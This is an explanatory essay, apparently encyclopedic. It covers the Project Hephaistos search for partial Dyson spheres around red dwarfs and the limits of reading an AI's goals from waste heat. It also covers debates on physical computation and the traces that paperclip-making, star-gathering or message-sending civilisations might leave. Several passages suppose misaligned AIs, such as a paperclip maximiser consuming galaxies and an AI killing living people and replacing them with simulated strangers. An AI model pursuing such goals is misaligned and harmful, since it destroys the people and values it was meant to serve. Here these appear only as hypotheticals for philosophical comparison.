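### Ten red dwarfs

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues reported that they had searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven with unexplained infrared light at 12 and 22 micrometres. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. The team later added three more stars. The extra light was consistent with spheres at 99–275 K that captured roughly 6–17% of their stars' light.

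*Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten stars had the sizes, masses and temperatures of ordinary adult red dwarfs. This made it less likely that the heat came from the warm discs of dust that young stars often have. Spectra of five of the stars also showed no signs of gas falling onto a young star. Astronomers hadn't seen such bright dust around mature red dwarfs before, so these results made the heat harder to explain.

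The heat could also have come from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE can't separate sources closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it could easily have combined the light of a star and a galaxy. Detailed radio observations soon showed that this had probably happened with one star, candidate G. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) identified a galaxy with an active black hole more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

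In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other nine candidates. They compared each star's precise position with the centre of its infrared light in the WISE images, and looked for faint neighbours in older images. If a galaxy behind the star was producing the heat, the centre of the infrared light should shift towards the galaxy at longer wavelengths.

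The James Webb Space Telescope settled two more cases, candidates D and E. Another *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reported that the telescope's images clearly showed a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the estimated temperature would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. Candidate D itself contributed only about 2% of the light at 15 micrometres.

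| Candidate | Temperature of the fitted sphere | Starlight it would capture | What follow-up has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | A nearby radio source, suggestive of a background galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Strong evidence of a background source |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Strong evidence of a background source |
| D | 178 K | 16% | A background galaxy |
| E | 180 K | 8% | A background galaxy |
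| F | 176 K | 17% | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| G | 100 K | 13% | A background galaxy with an active black hole |
| H | 130 K | 10% | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| I | 99 K | 15% | No obvious sign of a background source |
| J | 114 K | 6% | Marginal evidence of a background source |

The older data showed no obvious sign of a background source for candidate I, which may make it seem the most promising of those that remain, but they showed none for candidate D either. Suazo and colleagues had underestimated how often stars would line up with background galaxies, because they calculated the odds only for the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE detected at both of the longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that WISE may have detected some of those stars at both wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. They think that faint,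 dusty galaxies could account for all seven original candidates.

### Could a detection reveal the builders' purpose?

The candidates show how little information a few heat measurements contain. A galaxy billions of light years away looked like a 178 K sphere around a nearby star. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed these searches in 1960, warned from the start that infrared light alone wouldn't prove that intelligence was present. According to Wright's 2020 review, he later added that no one should call an object artificial unless it looked abnormal in at least two independent ways.

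If astronomers found a Dyson sphere, the best clue to its use would be a shortfall in its waste heat. A shell that captured far more energy as light than it gave off as heat would have to be storing the rest or sending it elsewhere. But the heat alone might not reveal a shortfall, because the ideal transmitter at 1 au around the Sun has the same size, temperature and heat output as a computing shell at 1 au around a red dwarf with 2.8% of the Sun's luminosity. To tell them apart, an astronomer would need to know the hidden star's mass, perhaps from its pull on a companion.

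Curtis and colleagues propose a similar test for galaxies, because Dyson spheres hide the light of stars but not their mass. If a galaxy's gravity implied many more stars than its light did, some of the stars might be covered. Gas and dark matter also add to the mass, so this would work well only if the spheres captured more than about 40% of the starlight. Their own search assumed that all captured starlight comes back as heat, so it didn't test for exported energy. The physicist James Annis had earlier searched for galaxies that were too dim, which could have revealed transmitters as well as computers. His search covered only about a hundred galaxies and could detect only those with more than 75% of their light hidden.

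Other clues would be weaker. Heat from several layers at very different temperatures would suggest dissipative activities or inefficient computers, and an extremely cold sphere would suggest computing. Neither clue would show whether the energy ran a garden or a paperclip factory, or whether a computer was simulating a mind or calculating pi. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for anomalies of any kind, without deciding in advance what a civilisation would build. This is sensible for the same reason as Wright's advice, but a search that doesn't depend on assumptions about the builders' goals is unlikely to reveal those goals.

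Watching a sphere for a very long time might reveal a change of use. Shulman's Eudaimonians, for example, would switch from launching probes to creating happy lives once the race for territory was over. If a shell at 1 au switched from ideally efficient launching to simulating minds, it would warm from 161 K to 394 K and give off about 36 times as much heat. The same change would occur if an AI raced for the same territory and then switched to calculating pi.

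## If only the computations differed, what would that difference be?

A swarm's heat can't be used to tell whether it is simulating minds or calculating pi, so the difference has to lie in what its chips are doing. Some philosophers have denied that there is a plain fact about what chips compute. They argue that almost any object can count as running almost any program. If so, a swarm that calculates pi also simulates happy minds, and so did the asteroids it was built from. The claim that aligned and misaligned AIs would differ only in their programs would then describe no real difference.

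### A rock that runs every program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known version of this argument in 1988. Chalmers (1996) goes through it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before rejecting it. The argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between two states, A and B.

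Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let s₁ be the set of exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Putnam defines two broader states:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. One works out which states the automaton would pass through, then groups the rock's states to match.

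In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude walls, but thought it would not solve the deeper problem that a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. He contrasted this with a heart, which pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it.

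### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton. To run a program, a system must also be able to respond as the program requires if its state or input were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are read as 0, 1, 0 and 1, it behaves like a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into its input. But in the evening, the same rock at the same starting temperature would cool instead. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the point with arithmetic. A process that can be matched to 3 × 3 = 9 once isn't multiplying unless it would also have given the right answers for other numbers.

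This requirement alone excludes too few systems. Chalmers shows that a system can meet it for every automaton that takes no inputs, provided the system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If the automaton does take inputs, the system also needs to produce the right outputs and keep a record of every input it has received. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. If the first machine had a dial and kept a record of its inputs, it would count as running the second machine's program.

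Chalmers's remedy is to describe a program's state as a list of separate parts, such as the cells of a memory, and to require a separate region of the physical system for each part. Each part's next state must depend on the previous states of the parts in the way the program specifies, for every combination of states they could have been in. This makes a false match almost impossible, because each part would need to contain a record of all the others. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, which is too long for any rock to hold.

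Chalmers admits that this definition is imperfect. It would still include an impossibly large system that kept such records, and it might wrongly exclude ordinary computers that move data, because a value would then have no fixed region. But these are edge cases, and the definition does exclude rocks and walls.

Under this definition, the two swarms run different computations. If someone flips a bit in the pi swarm's memory, some later digits of pi may come out wrong, but nothing happens that corresponds to a simulated person feeling slightly different. The swarms have identical chips, however, so the pi swarm would simulate minds if someone loaded the other program into it. Since the chips in both swarms would respond the same way to any given memory state, the difference between the swarms depends on the states they are actually in as well as on how the chips respond. Those states include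 the stored program, which is a pattern of electric charges that determines how the rest of the memory changes.

### A swarm that replays a recording

A third swarm's memory cells could go through exactly the same states as those of the swarm that simulates happy minds, but only because its chips were copying a recording. No earlier state of a simulated mind would then affect a later one, so by Chalmers's definition this swarm wouldn't run the mind program. He says the same of a videotape of his own life, which shows the right sequence of events but couldn't have responded to different ones.

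Some philosophers doubt that unused possibilities can matter so much. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system goes through the states of one particular run of a program over a limited time. Chalmers also mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose a machine is having an experience, and someone cuts a connection in a part that is idle at that moment. The cut affects how the machine would respond to some other input, but doesn't change anything that actually happens. Maudlin found it implausible that the cut could end the experience, and concluded that minds don't depend on computation.

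The puzzle is about whether computation is enough for experience. Whatever the answer, it is a physical fact that the chips in one swarm are calculating and those in the other are copying. An engineer could tell which swarm was which by changing a memory cell and seeing whether anything else changed.

### Stricter tests

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini propose that a computer's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they stand for. A system that works only because it stores all its past inputs fails this test, since its physical state reveals the whole history and the corresponding computational state usually doesn't. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that there is an objective fact about what a system computes, and that many physical systems compute nothing at all. Kersten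 (2026) adds in a review that the book's strongest category of computation also requires that someone could use the system for a computational purpose. Ordinary digital computers belong in that category, and the chips in both swarms presumably would too.

André Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, doubts that such a strict test is needed. Even if many computational descriptions are true of the same object, people can have principled reasons for choosing one. This may be enough for a scientist explaining a brain or a laptop, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know whether a swarm contains a billion happy people, because their existence presumably doesn't depend on which description a scientist finds useful.

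Research on present-day neural networks has revived Putnam's problem in a more practical form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat a program as a simplified causal model of the machine that runs it. Let L be the machine and H the program. An intervention i changes something inside the machine, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the program, and τ translates the machine's states into the program's. The machine runs the program if

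τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that the translation covers. In other words, changing the machine and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the program.

A rock would probably fail this kind of test, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any neural network matches any algorithm for its task if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network already gives the right outputs. In experiments, however, they also found perfect matches for language models with random settings, which could not do the task at all. The task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. When the researchers swapped internal values between runs on different sentences, the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted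 100% of the time.

The translation probably supplied the computation that the network couldn't perform, much as Putnam's definitions of a and b supplied the rock's. Sutter and colleagues found that as the language models learned, simpler translations became good enough. Counting only simple translations would solve the problem, but they know of no principled way to decide how simple a translation must be. Geiger and colleagues accept even the complicated matches as a minimal kind of implementation, but add that a match explains little unless it also predicts how the system will behave in new situations.

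For the two swarms, a vague limit on complexity is probably good enough. An engineer could write a manual explaining how the pi swarm's memory represents digits. A manual for reading the same memory as a billion happy lives would have to specify those lives in enormous detail, because the swarm isn't computing them. Borderline cases involve computations that are much more alike, such as two ways of simulating the same brain.

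### The same gate under two names

Searle's deeper worry was that what a system computes seems to depend on how someone labels its physical states. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses a gate that computes AND if +5 volts means "true" and 0 volts means "false". If the labels are swapped, the same gate computes OR, although nothing physical has changed.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that engineers choose the labels, such as which voltages to call 1, but they draw a different conclusion. The label doesn't affect whether a transistor switches at a given voltage. Ma and Kanai compare this to a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same if someone swaps the x and y axes. They propose that a computational property can matter for consciousness only if it stays the same under every relabelling that preserves the system's structure and shows up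 in how the system responds to changes. They accept that scientists must still choose which parts of a system to treat as variables, but think experiments can show whether they chose well.

A difference that is "only computational" is a physical difference in how the swarms' parts are arranged and how they affect one another. It would exist even if nobody were there to call one program a mind and the other a calculation. An observer adds only the names, so the simulated people would notice nothing if someone relabelled every 0 in the mind swarm as a 1.

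### Whether the difference includes experience

The swarms physically run different programs, but this doesn't show that either contains a conscious being. Alexander Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that symbols exist only for a conscious being who divides continuous physics into meaningful states. Computation would then depend on experience, so running a program could never create experience. Ma and Kanai describe one of his examples, a changing voltage that one person could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another as stock-market prices. They reply that this is true of a single sequence of voltages, but that a working computer also has a structure of possible responses, which limits how anyone can correctly describe it.

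Anderson and Piccinini believe that computation is objective but that consciousness probably also needs certain physical qualities. Kersten finds this part of their book a little hasty. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), an ordinary digital simulation of a brain may not be conscious if consciousness depends on the chemistry of living brains. If consciousness depends instead on how the parts of a system affect one another, the material doesn't matter, as long as the computer really has that organisation.

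Suppose consciousness needs something like living tissue. An AI that wanted happy conscious minds and knew this would not use the pi machine's chips. It would have to build brains, or devices with whatever property of brains turned out to matter, and perhaps keep them warm and wet. The two futures would then differ in the design of their devices and probably in the elements used to make them. So the claim that the futures would differ only in the programs they run is true only if there is an objective fact about which program a machine runs and, if the aligned AI's goal is to create conscious minds, ordinary chips can support such minds.

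### Reading the programs from outside

An astronomer would have far less evidence than an engineer with access to the chips. The Landauer limit doesn't depend on what the erased bits mean, so at a given temperature, erasing a digit of pi releases the same minimum heat as erasing an equal number of bits from a simulated person's memory. Patterns in the data can lower that minimum, in theory to as little as 47% of the usual value for a memory cell that holds 0 nine times out of ten. But an AI would probably use the energy it saved for more computing, and the shell would still radiate as much energy as it absorbed.

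Real chips release much more heat than the minimum, and the amount often depends on the data, because switching a wire from 0 to 1 takes energy that leaving it at 0 doesn't. Attackers have recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring tiny changes in the cards' power use. This works because the attacker can measure a single chip at close range.

With many chips, the changes average out. Suppose N chips each use power P on average, and each one's power varies independently by a typical amount s. The total is NP, but the typical variation in the total is only s√N, so the relative variation is

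(s/P)/√N.

These figures are illustrative and don't come from the works discussed here. If each chip uses 100 watts, the Sun could power about 3.8 × 10²⁴ of them. Suppose each chip's average power varies independently by 10% from one second to the next, depending on its data. The total would then vary by about 5 parts in 10¹⁴. An astronomer 10 light years away, using a telescope with a collecting area of 100 square metres, would receive about 2 × 10¹³ photons a second from a shell at 394 K. The random arrival of photons alone would make the measured brightness vary by about 2 parts in 10 million, about 4 million times the variation from the chips.

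An astronomer would have even less to detect than this suggests, because a satellite's solar panels absorb the same amount of sunlight whether or not its chips are busy. When a chip uses less power, the panel that supplies it gets a little hotter, so the total heat the satellite gives off hardly changes unless it stores energy or reflects some of the light away.

Averaging doesn't hide changes that all the chips make together. If a simulated civilisation had a shared night and saved energy in batteries until morning, the whole shell might dim and brighten in a regular rhythm. Light from the edge of a shell at 1 au arrives about eight minutes later than light from the nearest point, which would blur changes much faster than that but not a daily cycle. A rhythm would be a clue that the work came in cycles, though a machine computing pi could also produce one if it had regular maintenance.

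Messages between satellites might reveal more. A well-encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key, but an eavesdropper could still measure how much data went where. A large simulated society might exchange data constantly, while a pi machine could in principle split its work among satellites that rarely communicated, because some formulas give a distant binary digit of pi without the digits before it. To measure this traffic, the eavesdropper would have to intercept narrow beams inside the swarm, and would learn only which kinds of program were more likely.

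As far as physicists know, the exact laws of nature preserve information, so the details of every erased bit leave with the heat. But a shell at 394 K around the Sun gives off about 2.6 × 10⁴⁶ photons a second, and the information would lie in subtle correlations between them that no telescope could measure. The programs would therefore differ physically, but a distant observer couldn't use that difference to tell them apart.

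### Programs that both AIs would run

Many of the programs wouldn't differ much. Both AIs would have to keep their satellites from colliding, point their radiators away from the star, correct errors in memory, repair broken chips and watch for attackers. Both would also do physics and engineering until they reached technological maturity. An error-correcting code works the same way whether it protects digits of pi or a simulated person's memories, so two capable AIs might well find the same one.

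The share of computation that the two AIs have in common depends on the stage and the goal. At the frontier, it may be nearly all of it. In Shulman's example, instructions about creating welfare added perhaps a billionth to the data that a probe carried. Once a region is settled, an AI with a computation goal would want to minimize upkeep. If, for example, upkeep took 10% of the computing in both swarms, one swarm would use the remaining 90% to run minds and the other would use it to compute digits.

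A paperclip maximiser uses all its computing to support its factories, mines and defences, so an aligned AI might have counterparts for most of those programs. The large difference would be that the aligned AI would also simulate a vast number of people, while the paperclip maximiser would have a vast number of paperclips.

These supporting programs might still matter morally. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011), Brian Tomasik argues that a paperclip maximiser clever enough to take over would need many intelligent robots, engineers and scientists as well as factories, and some of these workers might be sentient. It would also have reason to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures. Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines". These are useful parts of larger programs, such as algorithms that learn from reward and punishment,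 that might be similar enough to the pain systems in our brains to suffer.

Simulations are another possible source. An AI that wanted to know how common aliens were might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, including vast numbers of animals that die in pain soon after birth. An AI that expected a war might simulate thousands of battles in detail to see how each would go. Both an aligned and a misaligned AI could have these reasons to run simulations.

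Tomasik doesn't assume that the aligned future would contain less suffering. People might simulate wildlife because they find it beautiful, and would tend to create minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer. He estimated about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would increase total suffering, not counting happiness. He thought some paperclip maximisers would cause more suffering than a friendly AI and some less.

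This forecast is about futures that humans control, which needn't be aligned. If people would on reflection object to suffering subroutines, an aligned AI would look for painless replacements, even slower ones. A misaligned AI might not. The two could then run different programs for the same task, and an engineer who compared their navigation software might find evidence of their values in it. An astronomer would still see no difference between them if the painless program used 1% more energy.

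It isn't clear that useful programs need anything like pain. An agent that can foresee damage may not need a crude signal to avoid it. Neural networks are usually trained by a separate procedure that measures the network's errors and adjusts it, and the network itself never receives that measurement as an input. Pain may have evolved because animals have to learn and act with the same brain. Something more like fear or stress might still be useful to a planner, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a program feels either.

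### Would misaligned AIs create happy minds too?

Some writers sympathetic to unaligned AIs think the comparison between happy minds and digits of pi is misleading, because it makes misalignment look like the loss of all value. Misaligned AIs might be conscious and enjoy making paperclips as some people enjoy collecting watches. A utilitarian who cares about everyone's happiness equally has no reason to care whether happy minds share human preferences.

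One argument is that consciousness may be common among sophisticated minds. It seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Several leading theories also tie consciousness to general features of information processing, which AIs could share. Another argument is that humans are not especially devoted to creating happy lives. Most people spend most of their money on themselves and their families, many would rather preserve wild places than fill them with new minds, and few are utilitarians. AIs that learn from human writing would pick up human moral concepts, and some might care about happiness more than people do. If these arguments are right, it is uncertain whether a utilitarian should expect more good from aligned AIs than from misaligned ones.

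The main reply is that minds created on purpose would vastly outnumber minds that arise as a by-product. In the earlier model, a paperclip maximiser with a ceiling on its research put 0.1% of its matter into computers. Suppose that 1% of this computing supports conscious workers, and that an aligned AI uses 90% of its matter for computers that run happy minds. The aligned AI would then devote 90,000 times as much computing to conscious minds as the paperclip maximiser. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters more which AI would try to create good lives than which would happen to have conscious workers. They also assume that people would want to use most of their matter to run happy minds. If people preferred a small population with enormous estates, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

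Critics also argue that a value is safer with those who already hold it. Suppose there are a million possible values and any civilisation gives equal weight to 1,000 of them. If people now value creating happy lives, an aligned future gives that value a weight of 1 in 1,000. A misaligned AI with 1,000 values drawn at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it, so the value's expected weight is 1 in a million.

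The other side answers that the AIs' values wouldn't be drawn at random, because the AIs would learn from human writing, and that simple ideas such as "create good experiences" may occur to many kinds of mind. They add that human values also change somewhat with each generation, and few people regard this as a catastrophe. The critics expect future humans to resemble present ones much more than AIs would, because future humans will have the same kinds of feelings and similar upbringings. They think people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for others. Neither side has much evidence, since the minds in question don't exist yet.

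### What makes the difference matter

The physical size of the difference between two sets of programs is a poor guide to how much better one is than the other, which depends on what is valuable. A swarm of minds in agony could use the same chips and simulator as a swarm of happy minds, with different starting data. These two swarms have more similar programs than the happy swarm and the swarm computing pi, but by most people's standards they differ much more in value.

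The table compares the swarm of happy minds with two misaligned alternatives, the pi machine and a system that runs just as many contented minds interested only in paperclips. The comparison assumes that programs can be conscious.

| What counts | Compared with digits of pi | Compared with contented minds that love paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and suffering, whoever feels them | Far better, unless the pi machine is itself very happy | About equal, if both are equally happy |
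| Satisfied preferences, conscious or not | Probably better, but the pi machine also gets what it wants | About equal, if both get what they want |
| Particular experiences, such as love, friendship and discovery | Far better, if the happy minds have these experiences | Better, perhaps by a great deal |
| The lives and wishes of people alive now | Better, if they survive or would have wanted this future | Better on the same conditions |

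The answer in the second row depends on how one counts preferences. The pi machine has one preference and satisfies it more with every digit it computes. If the preferences of larger or more powerful agents count for more, a machine the size of a solar system might outweigh billions of people. Most people who value satisfied preferences would probably want to count by individuals, or require that somebody feels the satisfaction.

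Someone who accepts Lerchner's argument and cares only about experience would think that none of these swarms feels anything, even the one whose program simulates agony. They would therefore care a great deal about the choice between chips and living bodies, but not about which program the chips ran.

Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could value two swarms of minds very differently, even if the minds were equally happy and had equally rich lives. One swarm might contain those people, living on as simulations by choice, while the other might contain strangers whom an AI created after killing everyone in the first group. The programs would be of the same kind and might differ only in whose memories they held.

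## Which goals would leave distinctive large-scale traces?

The swarm that simulated minds and the swarm that calculated pi looked alike because both AIs had goals that required running programs, which takes only chips and power. An AI whose goal involved a particular object, a particular arrangement of stars or an audience might have to use matter and energy in ways that most other AIs would have no reason to. Some of the results would be large enough to see from another galaxy. But a trace could show what kind of goal an AI had without showing whether people would endorse it.

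### Steel and living bodies

An AI that makes objects needs the right elements. In *Extrasolar Asteroid Mining as Forensic Evidence for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Forgan and Elvis (2011) considered what astronomers might see if a civilisation mined the asteroids around its star. They thought iron and nickel were likely targets, because much of both sinks out of reach on a rocky planet. The debris around such a star might contain less of these metals than expected from the star's composition. It might also include too few large asteroids and too much dust.

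Dust from slow asteroid mining would be easy to miss. Starlight blows the finest grains away within 100 to 1,000 years. At the rate people now mine iron on Earth, about a billion tonnes a year, extracting the iron from one 100-kilometre asteroid would take around 100,000 years, so the dust would disappear about as fast as the mining produced it. An AI that dismantled a whole asteroid belt in a few centuries could make a conspicuous cloud, unless it collected the waste. Forgan and Elvis concede that natural events, such as a collision between two very large bodies, could explain any one sign of asteroid mining, and that only several signs together would be hard to explain.

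Missing iron would show only that someone had been mining, since probes, computers and paperclip factories all need metal. More unusually, a paperclip maximiser that ran out of ready-made iron would have to fuse lighter elements into more of it to make as many paperclips as possible. Iron makes up only about 0.1% of the Sun's mass, and nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium. Fusing these into iron would release about ten times as much energy as a star like the Sun radiates in 10 billion years. The region would give off a lot of heat while the work lasted and then go dark, because finished paperclips don't need power.

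No natural process would leave a galaxy made almost entirely of iron. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) cites an estimate that ordinary matter will still be about 20% hydrogen and 60% helium after a trillion years. But an AI could leave such a galaxy whether or not its goal was to make iron objects such as paperclips. Iron nuclei are among the most tightly bound, so an AI that fused hydrogen only to power its computers could also end up with iron as waste.

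The size of the lumps might settle the matter. Ash can go into a heap of any size, but in a large enough heap of paperclips, the weight of the outer ones would crush those in the middle. The following estimate is rough and doesn't come from any of the works discussed here, except for the formula for the pressure at the centre of a uniform ball, which follows from one in Lineweaver and Norman (2010), *The Potato Radius*:

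P = (2π/3)Gρ²R²,

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ is the density and R is the radius. Suppose the ball is solid steel with a density of 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre, and that it can bear 500 million pascals. The central pressure reaches this limit when

R = √(3P/(2πGρ²)) ≈ 240 km.

A heap of paperclips is weaker than solid steel, but it is also lighter. If it has a tenth of steel's density and can bear a hundredth of the pressure, the limit is still 240 km. Gravity also overcomes the strength of natural materials at about this scale. Lineweaver and Norman found that rocky asteroids become round at a radius of about 300 km and icy moons at about 200 km.

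A steel ball of this size has a mass of about 4.6 × 10²⁰ kg, so a star like the Sun would provide enough material for about 4 billion. They would be hard to see. If all 4 billion orbited another star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, they would cover only about 0.3% of the sky as seen from that star. If an AI turned 100 billion Sun-like stars into steel balls and spread them across a disc the size of the Milky Way, they would block about one ten-billionth of the light from behind. An astronomer would detect a galaxy's gravity but almost no light, as if the galaxy were made of dark matter. The best evidence might be how individual balls bent the light of stars behind them, because the amount of bending depends on the balls' mass.

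Other products would leave different traces. If molecular squiggles were as hard as diamond and could bear 100 billion pascals, an AI could pile them into balls with a radius of up to about 7,600 km, larger than the Earth. An AI that wanted as many living people as possible would have to collect or make phosphorus on an enormous scale, because a human body is about 1% phosphorus by mass and the Sun is less than 0.001%. It would also have to keep its habitats warm, so they would still give off heat long after a paperclip maximiser's galaxy had gone cold.

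A galaxy of paperclips would be strong evidence of misalignment, because it's hard to imagine people deciding on reflection that they wanted one. Warm habitats throughout a galaxy would be more ambiguous, because they might house a flourishing civilisation or be the work of an AI that maximises the number of living people regardless of whether they are miserable.

### Bringing stars together

An arrangement goal is about where things are. An AI with such a goal could affect galaxies without making anything new out of them. The best-studied example is gathering stars into one place. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so within about 100 billion years every star outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be out of reach. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) proposes that an advanced civilisation would respond by surrounding distant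 stars with Dyson spheres and using the stars' energy to move them towards itself.

If a star has mass M and power output L, and a fraction η of its energy goes into moving it, its speed after time t is

v = √(2ηLt/M).

Hooper assumes that η is close to 1 and does not specify how the civilisation would achieve this. Reflecting a star's light in one direction would produce far too little thrust. The Sun would reach only 0.007% of light speed in a billion years, so the builders would also have to throw some of the star's material backwards. One can compare three stars using his formulas.

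| Mass of the star (Sun = 1) | Speed after a billion years | Time for which it shines steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% of light speed | about 560 billion years |
| 1 | 1.2% of light speed | 10 billion years |
| 2 | 3.4% of light speed | 1.8 billion years |

The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass, because heavier stars may burn out on the way and lighter ones may accelerate too slowly to escape the expansion of the universe. If the civilisation could travel and move stars at up to 10% of light speed, it could collect them from as far as about 160 million light years away. Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it otherwise would.

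An outside observer would see a region up to hundreds of millions of light years across where Dyson spheres hid most of the smaller stars, while the short-lived massive stars still shone. The spheres might give off less waste heat than usual because their energy would go into motion, but the material they threw backwards could be bright.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that nobody knows how to move stars, and that stars like the Sun won't last into the very distant future. It suggests that civilisations would instead move themselves to rich clusters of galaxies, which gravity already holds together. There they could travel from star to star for up to 10 trillion years. An astronomer might then see signs of activity in the clusters but nothing odd about the positions of the stars.

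Both proposals assume that the civilisation wants its energy in one place. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this depends on its goal. Colonies that can never contact one another again are of little use to a civilisation that values knowledge shared across the whole of it, but they are as good as any others to one that values happiness or beauty wherever it occurs.

In one of their calculations, an AI that spread at light speed and sent matter home could end up with about 2,700 times the mass of its original supercluster, but transport would use up more than 92% of the mass it reached. An AI that cared about the number of paperclips but not their location would leave the matter where it was and keep all of it. These figures are favorable to gathering because they assume that the AI can use dark matter as fuel.

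A region where someone was gathering galaxies would suggest a goal that needs contact between them. People might want that contact because they value a shared culture, and a misaligned AI might want it to build one enormous brain. Olson suggests that the purpose of rapid expansion could be to build a brain a billion light years across. An AI could also benefit from isolation, because the widening gaps between clusters would protect it from rivals.

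Another of Olson's examples is rearranging matter so that a region of the universe stops expanding, which would keep its parts in contact for much longer. According to his equation for cosmic expansion, the pull of matter balances the push of dark energy when matter is twice as dense as dark energy. By his figures, matter today averages a little under half the density of dark energy, so the builders would have to raise its average density in the region roughly 4.3 times and stop the existing expansion. They would also have to keep correcting the balance, because a region with slightly too much matter would collapse and one with slightly too little would expand again. Galaxies that neither drifted apart nor fell together across such a region would be very hard to explain naturally.

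Smaller arrangements can also show attachment to a particular place. Vidal and colleagues describe astrophysicist Hubert Reeves's proposal to mix fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core, which might make the Sun last about ten times as long. An AI that only wanted energy might do better to take the Sun apart and burn the hydrogen slowly, so someone who extended the Sun's life instead might care about the Sun itself or its planets. Physicist Martin Beech has suggested that blue stragglers, stars that look too young for their clusters, could be stars that someone has rejuvenated. But astronomers already have natural explanations for them, such as two stars merging.

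An arrangement that serves no practical purpose would be the clearest evidence of a final goal, because few other goals would give anyone a reason to build it. Hoag's Object, a galaxy with a nearly perfect ring of stars around a yellow core, has been suggested as an example, but Vidal and colleagues note that simulated collisions between galaxies can produce a similar ring. Even if someone had built it, we could infer little about their ethics from its beauty.

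### Messages

An AI whose goal requires an audience would want its work to look artificial. *Mathematical encoding within multi-resonant planetary systems as SETI beacons* (Clement, Raymond and colleagues, 2022) proposes writing a message in the orbits of planets. Neighbouring planets would have orbital periods in whole-number ratios, and together the ratios would spell out a sequence unlikely to arise naturally.

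They simulated four systems of six or seven planets, based on the numbers from 1 to 6, the prime numbers from 2 to 11, the Fibonacci numbers from 1 to 13 (in which each number is the sum of the two before it), and the "lazy caterer" numbers from 1 to 16 (the most pieces a pancake can be cut into with a given number of straight cuts). They then ran the simulations for another 10 billion years, including the period when the star swells up and shrinks to a white dwarf. Only the system based on the numbers from 1 to 6 became unstable. The other three could remain as evidence of their builders long after the builders had gone, without power or repairs.

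Altering something already bright might be easier. For example, pulsars, the remains of dead stars, sweep beams of radiation across space, and a satellite could block a beam in a pattern. *Listening to the Standard Candles* (2026) describes a search for coded timing in Cepheids and two other kinds of star that regularly brighten and fade. Vidal and colleagues expect a beacon meant for everyone to be strong, long-lasting and easy to decode, and to use many wavelengths. Well-encrypted private messages would be much harder to recognise.

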